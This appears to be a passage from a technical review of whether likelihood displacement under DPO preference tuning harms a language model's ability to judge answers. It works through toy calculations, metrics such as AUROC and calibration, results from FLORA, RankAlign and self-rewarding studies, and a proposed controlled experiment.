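after a prompt asking whether the answer is correct. Write $g_s$ for the gradient of $s$. As before, a small DPO step moves the parameters along $g^+-g^-$, so the validator's log-odds change at a rate proportional to

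$$g_s\cdot(g^+-g^-)$$

This rate can be positive or negative even when the preferred response is losing likelihood. Suppose a model has two parameters, with $g^+=(1,0)$ and $g^-=(2,1)$. The step goes in the direction (−1, −1), and the preferred response loses likelihood at a rate of 1. If $g_s=(1,0)$, the log-odds fall at the same rate. If $g_s=(0,-1)$, the log-odds rise, and the validator becomes more confident in an answer that the generator is now less likely to write.

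Displacement makes verification worse only if it carries over to the judging prompt and either lowers the scores of correct answers more than those of wrong ones or pushes some verdicts to the wrong side of the threshold. Shared parameters make such an effect possible but don't determine its direction, so the argument that displacement harms the validator is most likely to fail at this step.

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* contains a formula that helps explain why. It describes an idealized agent that has beliefs about which answers are correct and never gives one it believes to be wrong. For such an agent,

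$$p_G(y\mid x)=p_V(y\mid x)\;c(y\mid x)$$

Here $p_G$ is the probability of writing the answer, and $p_V$ is the probability the agent assigns to the answer being correct. The factor $c$ is the average chance of choosing this answer when the agent believes it is correct. $c$ depends on how common the wording is and how many other correct answers there are.

Suppose $p_V=0.9$ and $c=0.5$, so the agent writes the answer 45% of the time. If this falls to 4.5%, $c$ may have dropped to 0.05 while the validator's belief stayed at 0.9, or the belief may have dropped to 0.09 while $c$ stayed the same. In the refusal experiment, most of the lost log-probability seems to come from changes in wording, which would lower $c$. Real language models don't have such consistent beliefs, as the paper acknowledges, so the formula can't predict what a particular validator will do. But it shows that even a perfectly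 consistent model can undergo displacement without judging any worse.

### Likelihood as the quality score

Some validators score an answer by its log-probability or implicit reward, so they need no judging prompt. Rafailov and colleagues asked whether a DPO-trained model could label data for new prompts, which it could do by comparing implicit rewards.

Here displacement changes the score directly, but it may not change the ranking. If every answer to a prompt loses 20 units of log-probability, the order stays the same. The ranking gets worse only if correct answers lose more than the wrong answers they compete with, and in the training pairs DPO usually lowers the wrong answer more. Scores can also change a lot and remain about as useful. In *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025), perplexity rose by nearly half when a different model scored the same answers,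 but its correlation with correctness barely changed.

Displacement can harm a validator by moving probability to answers outside the preference pair. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives a toy case in which the DPO loss reaches zero with a probability of 0.2 on the preferred answer, 0 on the dispreferred one and 0.8 on a third. A validator that ranks by likelihood would put the third answer first, even if it is wrong. A test on preference pairs alone would miss this error because the validator still ranks the preferred answer above the dispreferred one.

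Implicit rewards have the same weakness. In the earlier three-answer example with $\beta=0.1$, they are −0.07 for A, −0.34 for B and +0.19 for C. If the starting model is the reference, every implicit reward is zero before training, so there is no earlier ranking to compare with. The implicit reward also omits a term that depends on the prompt, so it can rank answers to one question but can't be used to set a single cut-off across questions.

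### A judge trained on pairs of verdicts

A developer can also use DPO to train the judge. Each pair then contains two judgments of the same material, each usually a short critique followed by a verdict. *J4R* (2025) includes a DPO-trained baseline judge that learned from judgments by a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The larger model judged each example 20 times, and each training pair combined a correct judgment with an incorrect one. *FairJudge* (2026) instead uses a stronger teacher's judgment as the preferred response and a judgment from the current judge or a weaker one as the rejected response.

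Displacement is plausible in a validator because two judgments of the same answers can share most of their content and differ only in the conclusion. Many developers already counter it by adding an SFT term to the loss, which *J4R* describes as common practice in judge training. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) and *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) give the term a small weight, while *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) uses a weight of 1. The DPO loss in *FairJudge* has no such term. But its preferred judgments come from another model, so the trained model may have given them a low probability from the start, and a further drop may matter little.

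The correct judgment can become less likely without the judge making more mistakes. A judgment's log-probability is the log-probability of the critique plus that of the verdict given the critique. Suppose the critique's log-probability falls from −60 to −80 while the verdict's rises from −0.2 to −0.1. The judgment's log-probability falls by 19.9, but the probability of the correct verdict after this critique rises from 82% to 90%. The judge may now write different critiques, so measuring how often it is right requires sampling new judgments.

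Displacement has less room to do harm when verdicts are one word, because almost the only responses besides the two verdicts that could gain the lost probability are other spellings and text that isn't a verdict. The most doubtful premise is therefore that the lost probability moves to wrong verdicts.

Both this route and the shared-parameter one can affect a single model. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes meta-rewarding, in which a model rates its own judgments to create preference pairs for training it to judge better. Mistakes in those ratings could make the model a worse judge even without displacement.

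### A separate judge

Displacement in the generator can affect a separate judge only through the answers the judge reads. The judge's overall accuracy falls if the generator writes more answers of the kind the judge assesses less accurately. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. If hard cases rise from 10% to 50% of the generator's output, the judge's accuracy falls from 91.5% to 77.5%.

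For this to happen, displacement must change what the generator writes, and a fall in the likelihood of one wording may not do that. The new answers must also be harder to judge, which is far from certain. For example, a judge can easily notice when a model stops refusing unsafe requests.

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse of two answers looks better on the surface. Even after they corrected for the order of the answers, the judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, less often than guessing would. A generator that moved towards polished but wrong answers could therefore mislead a judge that hadn't changed. But the theory of displacement doesn't imply that probability will tend to move towards such answers.

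### A second meaning of the term

In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (July 2026), Rodriguez and a slightly different team use "likelihood displacement" in a sense that falls outside Definition 1. Their concern is that a model may seem better aligned only because its validator has degraded. They checked the validator's accuracy and AUROC and reported no "validator-side likelihood displacement".

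A validator can degrade without displacement in the original sense. If a developer runs SFT only on correct answers with the verdict "Yes", the model may learn to say "Yes" to everything, including wrong answers, even though every response in its training data has become more likely. Displacement can also occur without harming the validator. For example, a model may start writing "myocardial infarction" where it used to write "heart attack", which makes "heart attack" less likely, but still accept both as correct.

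One training loss can produce something much closer to displacement inside a validator. In RankAlign, Rodriguez and colleagues trained the validator to rank answers as the generator does, by minimizing

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ln P(\text{Yes}\mid x_w)-\ln P(\text{Yes}\mid x_l)\big]\Big)$$

where $x_w$ and $x_l$ are judging prompts about two answers, the first of which the generator finds more probable. This loss also depends only on a difference. Suppose the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.90 to 0.14 for the first answer and from 0.61 to 0.002 for the second. The gap has grown from about 0.4 to 4.2, so the loss has fallen, but the validator now rejects both answers. Definition 1 doesn't cover this case, because it concerns two responses to one prompt, whereas this loss compares the same response after two prompts.

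### Measuring a validator

Four measures of validator quality are common, and each can miss a failure that another detects. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy at zero log-odds treats every score above zero as "Yes" and counts how many verdicts are right. The difference matters when all the scores shift together, as in this invented example:

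| Answer | Log-odds | Verdict | Log-odds minus 1.5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | Yes | 0.5 | Yes |
| Correct | 1 | Yes | −0.5 | No |
| Correct | 0.5 | Yes | −1 | No |
| Wrong | −0.5 | No | −2 | No |
| Wrong | −1 | No | −2.5 | No |
| Wrong | −2 | No | −3.5 | No |

In both cases, every correct answer scores above every wrong one, so AUROC stays at 1. But accuracy falls from 100% to 67%, because two correct answers now score below the threshold of zero. Moving the threshold to −1.5 would make all the verdicts correct again. This failure would matter for a filter that accepts or rejects answers, but not for a program that picks the highest-scoring answer.

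Accuracy and AUROC can also move in opposite directions. Suppose three correct answers score 6, 5 and 4, and three wrong ones score 3, 2 and 1. AUROC is 1, but accuracy is only 50% because every score is above zero and the validator outputs "Yes" each time. If training changes the scores to 2, 1 and −1 for the correct answers and −0.5, −2 and −3 for the wrong ones, accuracy rises to 83% while AUROC falls to 0.89.

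Calibration measures whether the validator's probabilities match how often the answers are correct. Applying $\sigma$ to the log-odds gives $P(\text{Yes})$ divided by $P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})$. In the table, the shift lowers the average of this probability from 50% to 25%, though half the answers are still correct. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) measures calibration error by sorting answers into ten equal-sized groups by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaging the gaps. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. A validator that gives every answer a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated on this set, but its AUROC is only 0.5.

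All these measures depend on reading the verdict correctly, which requires adding the probabilities of all spellings of each word. Suppose the probabilities are 0.70 for "Yes", 0.05 for "yes", 0.20 for "No" and 0.05 for "no". If training swaps the probabilities of "Yes" and "yes", the log-odds computed from the capitalized words alone fall from 1.25 to −1.39, and the verdict seems to flip. With all spellings included, the log-odds stay at 1.10. Such swaps can happen, as in the Persona runs, where "Yes" lost most of its probability to variants of itself. Rodriguez and colleagues sum over capitalized and lower-case forms, with and without a leading space.

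Recording the total probability of all the "Yes" and "No" spellings also helps. If it falls from 99% to 5%, the log-odds compare two answers that the model now rarely gives. Xie and colleagues look only at the 20 most probable tokens and count anything else as zero. When a validator is very confident in "Yes", those 20 tokens may not include any spelling of "No". The confidence is then exactly 1, so all such answers tie.

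Generator–validator correlation measures how closely the two roles' scores follow each other across a set of answers. It requires no correct labels, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean that either role has improved. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* asks what we call a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, which has a common correct answer and a rarer one. Here are invented scores for these and two wrong answers:

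| Answer | Generator log-probability | Validator log-odds before | Validator log-odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack (correct) | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| Myocardial infarction (correct) | −8 | 3 | −2 |
| Stroke (wrong) | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| Pulmonary embolism (wrong) | −9 | −3 | −3 |

Before training, the validator classifies all four answers correctly, and its correlation with the generator is only 0.16. Training gives it the generator's preference for common words, so its scores follow how common each phrase is. The correlation rises to almost 1, while accuracy falls to 50% and AUROC to 0.75.

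Correlation also stays the same when all the scores shift by the same amount. In one RankAlign run, the correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.70 while the share of correct answers that the validator accepted fell from 100% to 5%.

### A test that would isolate the effect

Testing whether displacement itself harms a validator requires two models that judge the same answers and differ as little as possible except in displacement. Xie and colleagues came close to this by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on identical data with SFT, DPO and GRPO, for 1,600 steps each. Average AUROC over seven tasks was 0.806 before training, 0.879 after SFT and 0.785 after DPO. Calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034 with SFT and to 0.117 with DPO, so DPO made the ranking worse but improved calibration.

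This result doesn't show the effect of displacement, because the study didn't measure the likelihood of the preferred responses. Each model also judged its own answers, so the models weren't judging the same answers. The training data included judging prompts, which could have changed the verdicts directly. On four of the seven tasks, the score was the probability of the label the model had chosen, not a verdict on an answer.

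A cleaner experiment could go as follows:

1. Train several copies of one model on the same preference pairs in the same order, with no judging prompts in the data. Use ordinary DPO for one copy and *DPO-Shift* for the others, with factors such as 0.99, 0.95 and 0.75.
2. Check on held-out pairs that ordinary DPO lowers the log-probability of preferred responses and that the other copies lose less or none. Without this difference, there is nothing to test.
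3. Compare the copies at points in training where their average margins are equal, and report how far each has moved from the starting model.
4. Collect correct and wrong answers to new questions, with labels that don't depend on any of the models. Include the kinds of answers that became more likely during training.
5. Have the starting model and every copy score each answer twice, once by its log-probability and once by the validator log-odds summed over spellings.
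6. Repeat the training with several random seeds.

*DPO-Shift* suits this purpose because its factor can change displacement while the training data stays the same. Filtering pairs by CHES score would change the data, and an SFT term would add direct training on the preferred answers. Smaller factors also slow the growth of the margin, so the third step matters. A factor of 0.99 barely changed the margins in the original experiment, so it may give the fairest comparison.

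The coding data in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* would be a good model for the labelled answers. Each problem has at least ten solutions that pass its unit tests and ten that fail, written by a range of language models. The researchers also put the variable names of correct solutions in capitals, so that the solutions are unlikely but still correct. A validator that merely follows likelihood should do badly on these solutions.

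The results would support different conclusions:

| Copy with more displacement, compared with the matched copy | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same AUROC and accuracy | Displacement didn't affect the validator |
| Same AUROC, lower accuracy | The scores shifted, and a new threshold could repair the verdicts |
| Lower AUROC | The validator has become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones |
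| Same scores, but both copies worse than the starting model | Preference tuning did the damage, but displacement probably didn't |

Checking individual answers would strengthen the second or third result. If displacement is responsible, the correct answers that lost the most likelihood should also tend to lose the most log-odds.

A lower AUROC would not show whether the model has lost the relevant information or just fails to use it in its verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that when a judge's verdict is wrong, its internal activations can still contain the information needed for the right one. Researchers can recover that information with the help of human labels, although this gave no advantage on two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Applying the same method to both copies would help distinguish a loss of information from a failure to use it.

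The same runs would also test likelihood as a quality score, since the fifth step records likelihood. To test a judge trained on verdict pairs, one would replace the ordinary preference pairs with pairs of judgments. A separate judge needs a different comparison, because its scores for a fixed set of answers can't change. It would have to judge new, freshly labeled answers from each copy.

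## Evidence when one model both generates and validates

The claim that a trained model showed no "validator-side likelihood displacement" comes from tests of FLORA, a method that trains a single model to write answers and to judge them. In July 2026, FLORA's developers published validator scores from before and after training. These scores show whether the validator got worse, but not whether displacement played any part, because the developers didn't report whether the preferred answers had become less likely.

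### How FLORA corrects for common phrasing

FLORA aims to make a model's likelihoods agree with its verdicts. Raw likelihoods match verdicts poorly because they depend on how common a phrase is. To remove this effect, the developers return to the idealized agent described earlier, which writes an answer with probability $p_G=p_V\,c$. They then suppose that somebody asks the same agent for a wrong answer. The probability of writing $y$ becomes

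$$p_{G'}(y\mid x)=\big(1-p_V(y\mid x)\big)\,c'(y\mid x)$$

where $c'$ is the average chance of choosing this answer when the agent believes it is wrong. Dividing the first probability by the second and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{p_V}{1-p_V}=\ln p_G-\ln p_{G'}+\ln\frac{c'}{c}$$

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that "heart attack" is correct and equally sure about "myocardial infarction", but $c$ is 0.5 for the common phrase and 0.005 for the rare one. When asked for a correct answer, it writes the first 45% of the time and the second 0.45% of the time. If $c'$ equals $c$ for each phrase, it writes them 5% and 0.05% of the time when asked for a wrong answer. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 9 for both phrases, which is the odds of a 90% belief. The developers assume that $c'/c$ is close to 1 and acknowledge that this is hard to check.

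One version of the method, FLORA-Neg, uses the difference $\ln p_G-\ln p_{G'}$ as the corrected score. Another, FLORA-PMI, subtracts the log-probability that the model gives the answer when it hasn't seen the question. Even without training, both corrections improved how well Gemma-2-9B's likelihoods ranked correct answers above wrong ones on a test of following instructions. The raw likelihoods had an AUROC of 57.5 (out of 100), compared with 64.5 for FLORA-Neg and 81.0 for FLORA-PMI.

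The training loss has three parts:

- The preference term takes two answers to the same prompt and widens the gap between their corrected scores, in the order in which the validator ranks them.
- The generator term directly raises the log-probability of correct answers, like the SFT terms described earlier.
- The validator term raises the log-probability of the correct verdict on labelled answers.

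The preference term depends only on the difference between the two answers, so by itself it would let both become less likely, as DPO does. The generator term counteracts this. FLORA may therefore have caused little displacement. If so, a validator that still works well after training would not be evidence about whether displacement does harm.

### Validator scores before and after FLORA

The developers used three tasks: writing texts that must obey explicit constraints, such as a minimum length (IFEval, 20 test prompts), writing short Python programs (HumanEval, 82 test problems), and naming members of a category, such as types of furniture (ten test categories). They kept only combinations of model and task in which the untrained validator had an AUROC above 65, so the results cover only validators that already worked fairly well.

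The tables compare each untrained model with four trained versions. SFT uses only the generator and validator terms. The ± figures are standard errors, which reflect how much scores vary from prompt to prompt.

| Validator AUROC | Before | SFT | RankAlign | FLORA-PMI | FLORA-Neg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Gemma-2-9B | 78.4 ± 3.5 | 78.4 ± 3.7 | 70.5 ± 4.0 | 79.4 ± 3.2 | 79.0 ± 3.5 |
| IFEval, Qwen-3.5-9B | 82.1 ± 2.8 | 82.8 ± 3.1 | 82.7 ± 2.8 | 83.1 ± 3.3 | 83.2 ± 3.3 |
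| HumanEval, Gemma-4-31B | 90.8 ± 1.1 | 91.9 ± 1.0 | 91.6 ± 1.0 | 93.3 ± 0.9 | 94.0 ± 0.8 |
| HumanEval, Qwen-3.5-9B | 81.7 ± 1.3 | 86.5 ± 1.0 | 83.2 ± 1.2 | 86.3 ± 1.1 | 86.1 ± 1.1 |
| Categories, Gemma-2-9B | 94.9 ± 1.9 | 95.0 ± 1.8 | 95.1 ± 1.8 | 94.5 ± 1.9 | 94.6 ± 2.0 |
| Categories, Qwen-3.5-9B | 95.6 ± 1.8 | 95.1 ± 2.0 | 95.6 ± 1.8 | 96.0 ± 1.7 | 95.6 ± 1.7 |

| Validator accuracy at zero log-odds | Before | SFT | RankAlign | FLORA-PMI | FLORA-Neg |
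|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Gemma-2-9B | 59.7 ± 3.5 | 56.4 ± 2.9 | 61.4 ± 3.6 | 63.6 ± 2.8 | 67.5 ± 3.9 |
| IFEval, Qwen-3.5-9B | 70.8 ± 4.0 | 73.1 ± 3.8 | 62.8 ± 4.5 | 73.6 ± 3.8 | 71.8 ± 3.8 |
| HumanEval, Gemma-4-31B | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 79.6 ± 1.5 | 76.8 ± 1.6 | 85.8 ± 1.4 | 88.3 ± 1.1 |
| HumanEval, Qwen-3.5-9B | 65.3 ± 1.4 | 78.6 ± 1.2 | 74.3 ± 1.2 | 76.4 ± 1.3 | 78.3 ± 1.1 |
| Categories, Gemma-2-9B | 87.1 ± 2.5 | 85.3 ± 2.5 | 85.1 ± 2.7 | 84.6 ± 2.4 | 84.9 ± 2.7 |
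| Categories, Qwen-3.5-9B | 87.9 ± 2.9 | 84.8 ± 3.3 | 87.5 ± 3.2 | 86.8 ± 2.8 | 87.3 ± 3.0 |

FLORA never lowered AUROC by more than 0.4 points, and accuracy rose on IFEval and HumanEval. On the category task, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.5 points, but none of these falls is larger than the standard error of the score before training, so they may be due to chance. According to a figure caption in the paper, FLORA preserved or improved accuracy in all five settings, but the full results cover six settings and include these falls.

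The RankAlign results look more worrying. On IFEval, Gemma-2-9B's AUROC dropped from 78.4 to 70.5, so its validator seems to have become worse at distinguishing good answers from bad ones. In Qwen-3.5-9B, AUROC stayed level while accuracy fell from 70.8% to 62.8%, which suggests scores had shifted across the threshold. Both results are uncertain because there were only 20 test prompts. If the errors before and after training were independent, the drop in AUROC would be about 1.5 standard errors of the difference, and the drop in accuracy about 1.3. A prompt-by-prompt comparison could be more precise.

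RankAlign lacks FLORA's likelihood terms, but it also lacks the frequency correction and pairs answers to different prompts, so the comparison can't show that the likelihood terms protected the validator. The developers don't mention the direction of training as a difference, so their version of RankAlign probably trains answers to follow verdicts, as FLORA does. If so, its loss contains no judging prompts, and any change in the verdicts came through shared parameters. The same loss raised accuracy on HumanEval by 5.4 and 9.0 points, so it didn't consistently harm the validator.

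FLORA's preference term may contribute little to its gains. The validator term trains the model directly on correct verdicts, which could hide any harm from the rest of the training. On HumanEval, SFT raised Qwen-3.5-9B's accuracy by 13.3 points, while FLORA raised it by 11.1 or 13.0. For Gemma-4-31B, SFT achieved only about half of FLORA's gain or slightly more, but consistency fine-tuning, another supervised method, reached 88.2%, almost the same as FLORA-Neg.

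The coding gains may also come from the capitalized variable names, which the developers gave only to correct solutions. If they did this for the training problems too, as their description implies, a model trained on labelled solutions could learn to approve code with capitalized names. Its test accuracy would then rise even if it got no better at finding bugs.

Separating these explanations would require removing the generator and validator terms one at a time. The developers' ablation removes only the frequency correction and reports only generator AUROC and generator–validator correlation. On HumanEval, the generator's AUROC fell from 94.2 to 87.9 without the correction. A high generator AUROC doesn't rule out displacement, since it measures only ranking. So the results support the claim that FLORA did not seriously damage these validators, but the developers did not run the test that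 the term "likelihood displacement" implies.

### RankAlign and DPO in smaller models

The original RankAlign study is more informative about shared parameters because Rodriguez and colleagues trained models in both directions. Their main method trained a model's verdicts to follow its likelihoods, and a variant trained its answers to follow its verdicts. They also ran DPO on pairs of answers ranked by the model's own validator, and on pairs of verdicts, with "Yes" preferred whenever the answer's generator score was above average.

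The table shows validator AUROC out of 100. In the category task, the validator judges, for instance, whether a bee is an insect. In the synonym task, it judges whether one word can replace another in a sentence.

| Model and task | Before | RankAlign on verdicts | RankAlign on answers | DPO on answers | DPO on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, categories | 97.0 | 93.5 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 94.0 |
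| Gemma-2-2B, synonyms | 86.1 | 87.0 | 72.4 | 85.9 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, categories | 95.9 | 93.5 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 91.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, synonyms | 81.6 | 89.7 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, synonyms | 81.6 | 88.7 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 87.6 |

DPO on answers is the closest of these to ordinary preference tuning, and it barely changed the validator, whose AUROC fell by at most 0.2 points and rose by 1.3 in one case. This is reassuring, but the training was light, with at most 3,000 pairs and a low learning rate. The correct answers also moved up in the model's ranking of possible next words, so there may have been no displacement to cause harm.

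RankAlign on answers changed the models more, and the generator and validator results differ from what one would expect if displacement were the main source of harm. AUROC fell most in Gemma-2-2B on synonyms, from 86.1 to 72.4, even though the correct answers ranked slightly higher among the possible next words than before training.

The opposite happened in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mean reciprocal rank of correct answers fell from 0.154 to below 0.0005 while the validator's AUROC rose slightly. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the answer's position among the possible next tokens, and the mean is taken over the test examples. The token in position $n$ can't have a probability above $1/n$, because the $n-1$ tokens above it are at least as probable, so the correct answers' first tokens must have had an average probability below 0.05% after training.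 The wrong answers also dropped to very low ranks. The correct answers had almost certainly become much less likely, but the validator could still distinguish them from the wrong ones.

This is probably the study's clearest sign that a model's generation and validation can diverge. The evidence is still indirect because the study reports ranks after training, not the change in each answer's likelihood. It also covers only one model on one task.

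Training on verdicts could also damage the answers. On the synonym task, RankAlign raised the AUROC of Llama-3.2-3B from 81.6 to 89.7, but the mean reciprocal rank of its correct answers fell from 0.236 to 0.002. On trivia questions, the validator of the instruction-tuned Llama got worse instead. It accepted 64.3% of the correct answers before training and none afterwards, although the generator ranked those answers almost as highly as before. The trivia data contained only correct answers, so they can't show whether the validator could still distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Its scores may only have shifted below the threshold for acceptance.

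DPO on verdicts produced the most erratic results. Gemma-2-2B fell to chance on synonyms, while both Llama models improved by at least six points. The training labels came from the generator's scores, not the correct answers, so bad labels could explain the failure as easily as displacement. Rodriguez and colleagues also added a reference model to the main RankAlign loss, as in DPO, but this changed validator AUROC by at most one point on these tasks.

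### Training on answers the two roles agree on

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-30B on the cases where its generator and validator roles agreed. This method, consistency fine-tuning, has no preference term, so displacement should not occur on the training data as a whole. They repeated the procedure for three rounds and measured consistency and accuracy, but not likelihood.

Most of the validator's improvement came in the first round. Its accuracy on arithmetic rose from 74.3% to 86.9%, then fell to 82.9% by the third round, even though consistency between the generator and validator kept rising from 82.6% to 96.5%. Training on all the model's outputs, including those on which the two roles disagreed, left arithmetic accuracy almost unchanged at 74.5%, so the gain came from selecting for agreement.

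The method worked less well when Rodriguez and colleagues adapted it to their own tasks. On synonyms, validator AUROC fell in all three models, from 86.1 to 83.7 in Gemma-2-2B, from 81.6 to 78.7 in Llama-3.2-3B, and from 81.6 to 72.8 in its instruction-tuned version. The last drop is larger than RankAlign's drop on IFEval in the FLORA tests. Since plain likelihood training can lower validator AUROC this much, a drop after preference tuning is weak evidence of displacement unless there is a supervised run to compare it with.

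### Judging ability over rounds of self-rewarding

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers, scores them itself, and trains on the resulting preference pairs. If DPO on answers steadily damaged the model's judgment, the damage should build up over the rounds, because each round trains on pairs scored by the previous round's model.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tracked this in Llama 2 70B. The researchers first trained the model with SFT on instructions and on examples of judging. It then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one out of five, three times over. They ran DPO on the resulting pairs and repeated the procedure once. To test the judge, they compared its scores with human rankings of a fixed set of answers, which it had not seen in training:

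| Model | Pairs ranked as humans did | Rank correlation with humans (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on instructions only | 65.1% | 0.253 |
| SFT on instructions and judging | 78.7% | 0.279 |
| After the first DPO round | 80.4% | 0.331 |
| After the second DPO round | 81.7% | 0.349 |

Nearly all the gain in pairwise agreement came from the SFT examples of judging. The DPO rounds added 1.7 and 1.3 points, which could be chance in a test set of 541 examples, but there is no sign that judging got worse. Few of the preference pairs looked like judging, and the researchers suggest that the model became a better judge because it got better at following instructions in general. The answers changed considerably over the two DPO rounds, more than doubling in average length.

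The judging prompt affected agreement with humans far more than the DPO rounds did. Changing the prompt lowered agreement from 65.1% to 26.6% of pairs for the model trained only on instructions. Researchers who changed the judging prompt between rounds could easily mistake its effect for an effect of training.

The evaluation measured judging and answer quality but not the likelihood of the preferred answers. Displacement is plausible because the pairs were on-policy and the model changed a lot, but the preferred answers could also have become more likely on average if the margin grew fast enough. The experiment is therefore evidence that DPO on answers does not inevitably harm the same model's judgment, but it is only suggestive about displacement.

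*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern in mathematics, where the model judges individual reasoning steps. It reports that the model continued to judge well in later rounds, even though the researchers added no new judging examples after the start.

Self-rewarding often stops improving a model's answers after a few rounds. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes this to training that neglects judging skill. Meta-rewarding, described earlier, improved both judging and answers. Because it trains judging directly, this result doesn't show how training on answers alone would have affected the judge.

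Other evidence of a plateau concerns only the generator. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), one comparison model labeled pairs using its own verdicts. After the third round, the win rate of the version based on Llama-3-8B fell from about 22% to between 17% and 20%, depending on the scoring method. The judge might have become worse, but the researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts contributed to the drop.

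The verdicts may also have been unreliable from the start. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that when Mistral-7B labeled its own training pairs, labels from implicit rewards led to better results than labels from verdicts. The paper suggests that verdicts alone may be too unreliable in weaker models.

Theory doesn't settle the question either. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a model whose reward for an answer is the answer's own log-probability. The same probabilities both generate and judge the answer, so we can't infer from the analysis what happens to a "Yes" or "No" given after a separate prompt.

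### Self-verification after reinforcement learning

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* that using reinforcement learning to train a model to solve problems has no consistent effect on how well it judges solutions. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with GRPO for 1,000 steps. One copy of each model learned only to solve problems, and another learned only to judge its own solutions. All of them then judged solutions written by a different model, so a change in score can't come from a change in the solutions being judged.

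| Model | Judging accuracy before | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 45.58% | 45.95% | 62.31% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59.82% | 55.19% | 65.69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.46% | 68.84% | 69.50% |

Training to solve problems left the smallest model's judgment unchanged, made the middle (3B) model's worse and made the largest model's better. The average change was only 0.04 points. Correct answers may have lost likelihood in these runs, as Deng and colleagues observed in other GRPO training, but Chen and colleagues measured only accuracy. They also didn't report AUROC for these tests, so it is unclear whether the 3B model lost some ability to distinguish good solutions from bad ones or only became too strict or too lenient.

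Learning to judge carried over to solving much more clearly. Models trained only to judge averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, in order of model size, while those trained only to solve problems averaged 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. Shared parameters can evidently transfer useful skills between the roles, so a change in one role doesn't have to harm the other.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compares 37 models on nine benchmarks by verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If 60% of a model's answers are correct, and 75% of the ones the verifier accepts are correct, the gain is 15 points. Post-training for reasoning reduced the gain when models checked their own answers, which looks at first like damage to self-verification, but increased it when they checked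 answers from other model families.

The second half of this finding makes a general loss of judgment unlikely. Lu and colleagues found that stronger models more often accepted wrong answers when they, or related models, had written them. They also suggest that reasoning models leave fewer errors for a final check to catch because they already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Lu and colleagues measured accuracy, errors and gain, but not the likelihood of preferred answers, and the finished models they compared differ in much more than displacement.

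## Evidence from likelihood scores, trained judges and separate judges

The earlier three-answer example showed how displacement can mislead a validator that scores answers by likelihood or implicit reward. After training, the preferred answer A was much more likely than B, but C, which wasn't in the pair, had the highest probability, at 0.69 compared with 0.30 for A.

### Choosing the best of several answers

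This matters most in best-of-n selection, where the model writes several answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose only A is correct and the model writes five answers:

| Method | Chance of ending up with A, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 60% | 30% |
| Best of five by likelihood | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Best of five, chosen by a validator that accepts only A | 99.0% | 83.2% |

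Before training, selection by likelihood picks A whenever A appears, but after training it picks A only if A appears and C doesn't. Displacement has halved how often the model writes A, but has almost removed A from the selected answers. Implicit rewards would lead to the same choices after training because they rank the three answers in the same order. If C were also correct, selection by likelihood would be right almost every time.

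Real models can write far more than three answers, so the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of choosing among five candidate answers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, picking the answer with the highest average log-probability per token raised accuracy by 5.1 points for Llama 3.1-8B, 2.5 for Tulu 3.1-8B and 2.1 for OLMo 2-7B. Picking the answer that the same model most confidently judged true raised accuracy by 3.0, 2.1 and 6.2 points, respectively.

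Tulu and OLMo had both gone through DPO, so likelihood can evidently remain useful as a score after preference tuning. But the experiment did not test the models from before DPO, so it doesn't show whether likelihood was more useful then. On MATH500, the table gives a change of exactly zero for likelihood in every column for all three models, which looks more like missing scores than a real result. Choosing answers by the model's own verdict raised accuracy there by 4.0 to 8.8 points.

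### How well implicit rewards rank new answers

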